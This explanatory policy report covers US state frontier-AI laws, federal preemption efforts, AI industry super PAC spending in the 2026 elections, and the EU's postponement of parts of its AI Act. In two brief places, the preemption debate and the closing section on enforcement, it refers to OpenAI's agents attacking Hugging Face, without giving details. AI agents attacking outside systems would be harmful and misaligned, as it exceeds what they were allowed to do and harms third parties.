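A state can regulate companies that do business there unless federal law already controls the issue. The large developers sell their models nationwide, so one state's law can apply to nearly all of them. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

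States can also pass laws more easily than Congress, where a bill usually needs a House majority, 60 of 100 senators and the president's signature. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. California acted first with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and called a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

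Preemption could stop this. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can choose how far the override goes. Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York's gave them 72 hours. Congress could make the federal rule a floor, which would let New York keep its shorter deadline, or a ceiling, which would give developers 15 days everywhere. Congress could also forbid state rules without writing any of its own, which would leave developers with no deadline.

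### What California left out the second time

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote California's law and an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047. The state senate passed the earlier bill by 32 votes to 1, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), but Newsom vetoed it later that year. The table compares the two texts, which the policy database AGORA reprints as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

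| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Written before training, with a way to shut the model down | Published, with no shutdown duty |
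| Release | Banned if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on risks and tests |
| Outside audit | Every year | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
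| Start | Audits and the largest penalties from January 2026 | January 2026 |

The most important change is to the release rule. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue a developer for releasing a model that was too dangerous. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety plan, with a possible penalty if it doesn't, but lets the developer decide what the plan treats as too dangerous. A company with a lax plan could therefore release a risky model without breaking this rule.

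The penalties fell sharply too. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, the cheapest the bill covered, and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion. The latter is 100 times the limit in SB 53. However, SB 1047's penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

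The final text of SB 1047 required "reasonable care", and a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety work. Some later descriptions make the bill sound harsher than it was. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* says it imposed strict liability, which would make a developer responsible for harm no matter how careful it had been.

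SB 1047 would also have given the federal AI Safety Institute some indirect legal force. The bill required California's rules for auditors to be at least consistent with guidance from the institute and NIST. The institute had no regulatory powers, but it could then have influenced binding audits in the state where much of the industry is based. Any later administration could have done the same by rewriting the institute's guidance.

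The veto weakened California's safety requirements more than it delayed them. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the same month that SB 1047's audits would have begun. Under the state's usual rule for new statutes, SB 1047's other duties would probably have started a year earlier.

Fisher Phillips attributed the veto to fears that the bill would hurt California's competitiveness in AI. A governor whose state depends on the industry could worry about this without being lobbied. SB 53's opening section also credits an expert working group and a report on frontier AI policy prepared for the governor. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53's sponsors included Encode and the Secure AI Project, two groups that campaign for AI safety. They may have preferred a narrow law to a second veto. So the veto probably led to the weaker text, but lobbying's role in the veto is unproven.

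### How New York's law changed after it passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The table shows the main changes and the reasons law firms or officials have given for them.

| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 | Published explanation |
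|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training | The main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Matches California |
| Penalty for a first violation | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million | Closer to California |
| Penalty for later violations | Up to $30 million | Up to $3 million | Closer to California |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator | Goes beyond California |
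| Start | Earlier than January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Gives developers time to adjust to the new scope |

The figures come from two law firm publications, Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act as passed also banned deploying models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

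Hochul's only documented objection to the bill was that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a reason to define the duties more clearly, but it doesn't explain cutting the penalty from $10 million to $1 million, since both amounts are equally specific. The cut was most likely meant to match California's law, which most of the amendments follow, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

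Lobbying may have helped soften the bill. Industry advocates objected when it passed, and the New York State Senate's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, described "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists". The text became easier on companies after this pressure, so the case passes the first part of the causal test and some of the second. But it is hard to link any single amendment to a company's request, and the press release came from the bill's supporters, who had a reason to stress how much opposition they had overcome.

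Federal pressure may also have influenced the New York law. On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed it, President Trump ordered a federal campaign against state AI laws. A New York law that resembled California's would be harder to attack as part of a confusing patchwork. The only evidence for this influence is the timing, and Hochul's talks with legislators may have started before the order.

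The amended law is stricter than California's in several ways. Developers have to report incidents within 72 hours and pay fees to fund the new office, which can write further rules. A company that controlled the amendments would probably not have asked to pay for its own regulator. The $3 million penalty for repeat violations is also higher than California's, although the amendments cut it by 90% from the sponsors' original figure.

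### Attempts to override the states

The industry's clearest defeat came on 1 July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) listed the vote among several setbacks for companies that wanted a single national standard.

The administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a proposed statement that existing federal rules could override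 a law like Colorado's AI Act.

None of these steps was a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order can't repeal them. But a president can use one to start lawsuits and threaten funding, and a state may change course before a judge rules.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, or legislators may have had their own doubts about the original act.

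In Utah, Fiefia proposed a bill that would make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, as the letter had asked, though the senators might have rejected it anyway. The letter does not show whether a company had asked the White House to intervene.

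After the letter, Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a Republican primary in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back.

### The federal bills of 2026

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a shorter ban in their discussion draft of 4 June 2026. The draft would have stopped states for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban, from regulating how companies build AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. The draft would also have put the US centre into law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning that Congress would take over the subject.

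State politicians objected quickly, with 203 legislators from 42 states warning in a letter on 16 June that technology companies would use a preemption clause to challenge state measures in court. An AI safety group complained that the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan then divided the 269-page draft into 11 bills, because a single bill would have had to go through up to eight committees. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful models to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent audits. In return, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas.

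This exchange would give some companies more duties than they have now. For example, a developer regulated only by California would face a new audit requirement, because California has none. But Congress would also block any stricter state rules on the same subjects, and a future Congress would find it hard to strengthen the federal law if companies and their allies opposed the change.

The bargain changed after Democrats won both chambers in the elections. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal requirements a minimum instead of a maximum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to help build new ones.

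Obernolte still hoped to pass a bill before Republicans lose their majorities on 3 January 2027, and some Democrats also want a vote in the session's last weeks. Ted Lieu of California, who will join the House Democratic leadership, wants Congress to pass his bill allowing the Department of Homeland Security to order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. He told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a federal ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The two parties may therefore fail to agree on a text.

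### The case for a single national standard

The best argument for a national standard is that the worst risks cross state borders. A model that helps someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous if its developer complied with California law. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, said the federal government should deal with such catastrophic risks.

Companies also worry about conflicting duties. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the information they can keep to do so. He argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law.

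But those bills cover every use of AI, and many would remain in force under the FRONTIER Act. Frontier safety laws conflict less with each other. New York rewrote its law to match California's definitions, so a developer can use much of the same paperwork in both states. SB 53 also lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule, if California finds that rule at least as strict. States can reduce duplication this way without giving up their own laws.

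The chief economist of CCIA, a group that wants federal preemption, estimated that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, on the assumption that companies would adopt AI faster without state rules. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast about economic growth, and it doesn't count the cost of accidents that a state law might prevent.

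Opponents mainly object to the length of the proposed ban. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. California passed SB 53 less than three years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the assumptions behind a three-year ban could easily be out of date before it ends. Butler suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. This would give companies the single standard they want, but presumably a stricter one than many of them hope for.

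### Who paid for the super PACs

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, the first large one devoted to AI, started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that had raised a large fund to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward those who didn't. Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future.

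The table gives the two networks' main figures, mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter rules for developers |
| Donors include | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
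| Largest fight, over Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The side that wanted stricter rules spent more in this contest, which doesn't fit campaigner Brendan Steinhauser's claim that all the money was on the side of having no regulation. But both networks have ties to AI developers, and neither wants to stop the technology.

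Amodei gave Public First $1 million of his own money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Anthropic's gift therefore did not pay for campaign advertisements, but it could still help the network's cause, for example by paying for policy work that other donors would otherwise have funded.

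Leading the Future works through one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run issue ads without naming its donors. The network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to the newsletter article *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (hrnews1, 2026), which cites the news site NOTUS. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Sledge's article, reports that the network also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies and that a watchdog group alleged this broke disclosure rules. If the allegation is right, voters couldn't easily see where some of the money went.

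### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, out of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries, by Sledge's count from federal records. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

Bores, a critic of the industry, lost even though Public First reportedly spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him. If spending alone had decided the race, he should have won, so his defeat doesn't show that industry money caused it. The attacks may have been more persuasive than the support, or Democrats may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers can't measure the effect of the spending because they can't observe how Bores would have done with no outside money on either side.

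Leading the Future won, but it also lost some donor support. Many OpenAI employees were angry about the campaign, and Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself in October and said he would not give again. Bores thought the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

### What the November results show

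After the primaries, both networks largely avoided close races. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to Sledge. Bot Mutiny reported that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, though it still had $34 million available. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. They may also have thought advertisements work better in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates.

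This explains much of Leading the Future's 85% success rate. A group that supports 40 candidates in safe seats can report about 40 wins even if its advertisements never change a vote, so such wins are poor evidence of electoral power. The support may still be useful, since a member of Congress might be more willing to meet a donor who helped.

The network's largest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The network and an allied super PAC spent between $4 million and $5 million on her, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) and other reports. Two Republicans the network backed in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

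Public First did better. Wiener won a seat in the House, and so did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. The network had sent $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Both men wrote state AI laws and will be able to argue against preemption in Congress. But both were Democrats in a very good year for Democrats, and several Republicans whom Public First supported lost.

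*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) described strong national headwinds against Republicans, which could explain most of these results without any AI money. Public opinion on AI may have added to those headwinds. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. However, voters angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view on safety audits.

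Campaign money can also fail to secure a winning candidate's support for the funders' policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats the network helped most, called for federal guardrails.

The threat of spending may matter more than the spending. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told WIRED that the network had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying quiet on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. This effect is hard to check because election results don't show when a legislator has decided not to introduce a bill. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expected members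 of Congress to fear voters more than AI money after November, a prediction that will first be tested in the incoming Congress.

### Where companies lost and what they can still block

Industry lobbying has not always stopped or weakened state AI laws. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. In July, Illinois adopted a law that requires audits, a requirement that California had dropped two years earlier. In September, California passed further AI laws with the support of some developers, though that support is hard to interpret without knowing how much the laws required of them.

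The industry is better placed to block bills in Congress than to pass its own. Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they need to end debate on most bills, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed to the 60-vote rule after the election. A determined opponent can use these obstacles to stop a strict federal law or demand changes to it.

The same obstacles that make a federal law hard to pass also protect state laws. If Congress passes nothing, SB 53 stays in force and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies that want Congress to override those laws now need votes from Democrats, many of whom will expect audits and incident reporting in return.

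## How the European Union postponed part of its AI Act

Opponents of American state AI laws have tried to defeat them, soften them or persuade Congress to override them. In the European Union, the AI Act had already passed when dozens of chief executives asked for more time in July 2025. A year later, the EU granted part of the extra time they wanted, postponing its rules on high-risk uses of AI by 16 months and its rules on high-risk AI in regulated products by 12 months. It kept the original dates for its rules on general-purpose models, the rules that matter most for testing frontier AI.

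### Two groups of duties with different dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages to give companies and governments time to prepare.

Whether the Act's high-risk duties apply depends on what an AI system is for. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and AI that works as a safety component in products covered by those laws can also count as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other things.

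The other group covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models also have to address risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

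The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the dates. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin.

| Rule | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
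| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Commission's powers to enforce the general-purpose duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |

The postponement will have some permanent effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements take effect has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, and the cut-off for this exemption moved with the start date. A company that launches a hiring tool in October 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. Under the original dates, the tool would have had to comply from its first day. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

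The Omnibus also changed what some rules require. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to support this. A new definition of "safety component" excludes AI intended only for purposes such as convenience or better performance, and the provider decides what its system is intended for. Other changes made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that are intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic, non-consensual intimate images of people, or that foreseeably generate such material because they lack adequate safeguards.

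### From refusal to proposal

On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, published a letter to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Euronews (2025) reported that they wanted a "two-year clock-stop" on the duties for general-purpose AI, due in August 2025, and for high-risk AI, due in August 2026. They said the delay would let companies implement the rules properly and give the EU time to simplify them.

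Until then, most of the lobbying against the Act had come from large American technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The new signatories included Airbus and Lufthansa. Companies like these mostly use AI or build it into products, so the high-risk rules probably mattered more to them than the rules for general-purpose models.

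The Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, refused the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "There is no grace period, there is no pause," according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

But the idea also had support from governments. That summer, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that a Polish government paper had raised the possibility of a law to "stop the clock", as the EU had already done with companies' sustainability duties. China Daily, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that the US government and American technology companies had also lobbied for a delay. More than 30 European AI start-ups had criticised the AI Act in a separate letter that week.

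On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after Regnier's refusal, the Commission proposed the Omnibus. *EU announces major digital and data simplification package*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, said the delay followed intense lobbying by businesses and "perceived pressure from the Trump administration". The word "perceived" is appropriately cautious because the firm cited the general political climate rather than a particular American demand.

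According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the proposal would start the duties for high-risk uses six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and the duties for products 12 months after that confirmation. If the Commission never confirmed this, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, both had to agree to the postponement. Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026 and the final text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* noted that publication came "at the very last minute", on 24 July. The original duties for high-risk uses would have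 started automatically if the talks had lasted a few weeks longer, so both institutions had a strong reason to settle.

### What companies asked for and what they got

The chief executives had asked for 24 months. They got 16 for high-risk uses, two-thirds of their request, and nothing for general-purpose models.

The final law gave companies more time than the Commission's proposal might have, because legislators dropped the link to standards and turned the latest possible dates into fixed ones. If the standards had been ready by the end of 2026, the Commission's version could have started the duties for high-risk uses in mid-2027, about five months earlier than the final law does. Legislators may have chosen fixed dates because they are easier to plan for, rather than to give companies more time.

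Manufacturers also gained a change that the Commission had apparently not proposed. The proposal covered the AI Act and an aviation law, but the final text also amends the EU's machinery regulation. The change removes machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and requires the Commission to add corresponding ones to the machinery rules by August 2028. This suits companies that would rather deal with one law than two, though they may still have to do much the same work.

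American pressure doesn't explain the pattern of delays very well. If Washington's objections had decided the matter, the EU's obvious choice would have been to postpone the duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers. Instead, it postponed rules that also worried many of its own manufacturers. However, the general-purpose duties had already begun when the Commission proposed the delay, and suspending rules in force is harder than postponing future ones. American pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to postpone the rest.

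### Lobbying in Brussels

Much of the evidence on digital lobbying in Brussels comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics. They used the EU's transparency register, in which companies declare their own lobbying costs. According to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, the digital industry's annual spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, an overall increase of 56%.

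Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reported that the ten biggest technology companies spent more on lobbying than the top ten in pharmaceuticals, finance and the car industry. Meta alone budgeted more than €10 million. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a research group critical of large corporations, put the 2025 lobbying spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than €35 million.

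These figures show that the industry can afford a great deal of lobbying. But they cover lobbying on all EU digital laws, including those on data protection and competition, so they don't show how much companies spent on the AI Act or its start dates. They are also a poor guide to lobbying by manufacturers such as Airbus and Siemens, which the register's users would not normally count as part of the digital industry.

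Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also found that Google, Microsoft and Meta had met far-right groups in the European Parliament more often before the Commission published its proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said this was largely because the far right had expressed support for the Commission's deregulation plans. If so, the companies were often meeting politicians who already agreed with them, which changes few minds but can help to assemble a majority.

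The two groups made their most direct claim about influence in January 2026, when they compared eight major changes the Commission had proposed to EU digital laws with the industry's demands. Seven closely matched the positions of large technology companies or their lobby groups, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). The eight changes included amendments to privacy law as well as to the AI Act.

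Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl openly opposed the proposals, which their *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) called a Christmas present to Trump "and his tech oligarchs". Their opposition doesn't make the comparison wrong, since anyone can check the texts. But similar texts don't show who persuaded whom, and the groups chose which changes to compare. Parliament and the Council also later altered the proposal the groups studied. The groups' emphasis on American companies fits the postponement less well than the rest of the package, because the best-documented request for postponement came from European industry.

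Companies can also shape the documents that explain how to comply with a law. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half the members of the committee writing the AI Act's technical standards came from companies or consultancies. That gives industry a clear opportunity to influence the standards, but the member count doesn't show whether the committee adopted industry's positions. The committee also needs what AI developers know about testing their systems.

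The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI raised similar concerns. Independent experts drafted this voluntary document to help developers show that they meet their legal duties. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that model developers had separate workshops with the lead drafters, while most of the other participants, nearly 1,000 in all, had fewer chances to be heard. Developers need to explain what is technically possible, but private sessions make it hard for others to correct them.

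Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta's refusal suggests that the companies did not simply write the code for themselves, though an earlier draft could still have been stricter because it met fewer of their requests.

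### Whether the rules were ready

The official reason for the postponement was that companies were still waiting for technical standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities. The Omnibus cites these delays and concludes that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. A standard turns a general duty, such as making a system accurate, into specific steps or tests. A company that follows an approved standard is also legally presumed to have complied.

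The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to set up their national authorities, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point, according to a parliamentary briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

Hanane Taidi of TIC Council, a trade group for companies that check products for compliance, told Euronews (2025) that the system could not fully function until the national authorities were in place. The group's members stand to earn money once the Act applies, so they had little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

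But the lack of approved checkers was a weaker reason to postpone the duties for high-risk uses. According to the Omnibus, only biometric systems among the uses in Annex III may need an outside assessment. A developer of hiring software, for example, can assess its own product. It could also comply without the standards, although it would be less certain that a regulator would accept its work.

The Omnibus, the plan to postpone the rules, also seems to have caused some of the delay in guidance. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing examples of high-risk and other uses, and Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026) attributed this largely to the Omnibus. By July, legislators were citing delayed guidance as a reason for the Omnibus.

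Industry may have contributed to the late standards. Company employees held many of the seats on the standards committee, which worked by consensus, so a determined group could have slowed it down. There is no public evidence that anyone did this on purpose, and companies preparing to comply had good reason to want the standards soon. Industry was not responsible for appointing national authorities or writing the Commission's guidance. But once companies and governments were openly discussing a delay, everyone involved had less reason to hurry.

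The Commission kept to the original start date when another document was late. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties for those models began. The Act already gave providers a year from that start date before the Commission could fine them. Legislators could have used a similar grace period for high-risk systems, with duties from August 2026 and penalties later.

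South Korea's national AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, so the grace period spares companies less than a similar one would in Europe. It still lets officials learn which duties companies struggle with while those duties legally apply. But a company that expects no fine may do nothing until the grace period ends. Europe's postponement is simpler for companies, but people who apply for jobs or loans will have to wait until December 2027 for the EU Act's high-risk protections.

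Lobbying probably helped cause the European delay. Companies asked for it before the Commission changed its position, and they got most of the delay they requested for high-risk uses. The missing standards and authorities are also a good explanation for why companies got some relief, and might have led to it without any lobbying. But they don't explain as well why the EU postponed the duties and not just the fines.

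### The AI Office's powers and staff

The part of the Act that kept its dates depends on the Commission's AI Office for enforcement. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models and order corrections. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said before these powers took effect that "access to models will become mandatory" where necessary.

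The British institute has no such power. But the AI Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, so the AI Office might not have been able to demand a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic restricted to American organisations.

The office has few people to use its powers. Virkkunen said 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. The Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS) estimated that about 35 people supervised the most powerful models and said the work would probably need more than 150. It blamed slow recruitment largely on the EU's rigid pay scales, which can't compete with private-sector AI salaries.

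A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The current team is about a quarter of that size and less than half the size of the British institute, which isn't responsible for investigations or fines.

The Omnibus increased the office's workload by giving it sole responsibility for many AI systems built by the same corporate group as the underlying model, and new powers over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The law's introductory text says the Commission should give the office adequate staff and money, but leaves the amounts to the normal EU budget process. Outside experts may help. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist,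 as lead scientific adviser and would have the support of a 60-member scientific panel.

The office is part of the Commission, not an independent regulator. This could matter in a dispute with an American developer, because the Commission also conducts the EU's trade negotiations. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the US administration might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

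No published evidence shows that such threats have stopped an AI Act case. Such evidence would be hard to find, since a decision not to open a case may leave no public record. But the fine against Google shows the Commission was willing to penalise a large American company even when it could expect a hostile response.

The AI Office began cautiously. The European Commission described technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice" for checking compliance, and said that one important thing would stay the same in August. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, took the requests as a sign that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready.

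Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, which it dates to 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Missing summaries were probably the easiest breaches to identify, since anyone can see whether a company has published one.

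Some people wanted the office to act faster. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of advanced AI, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism in Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

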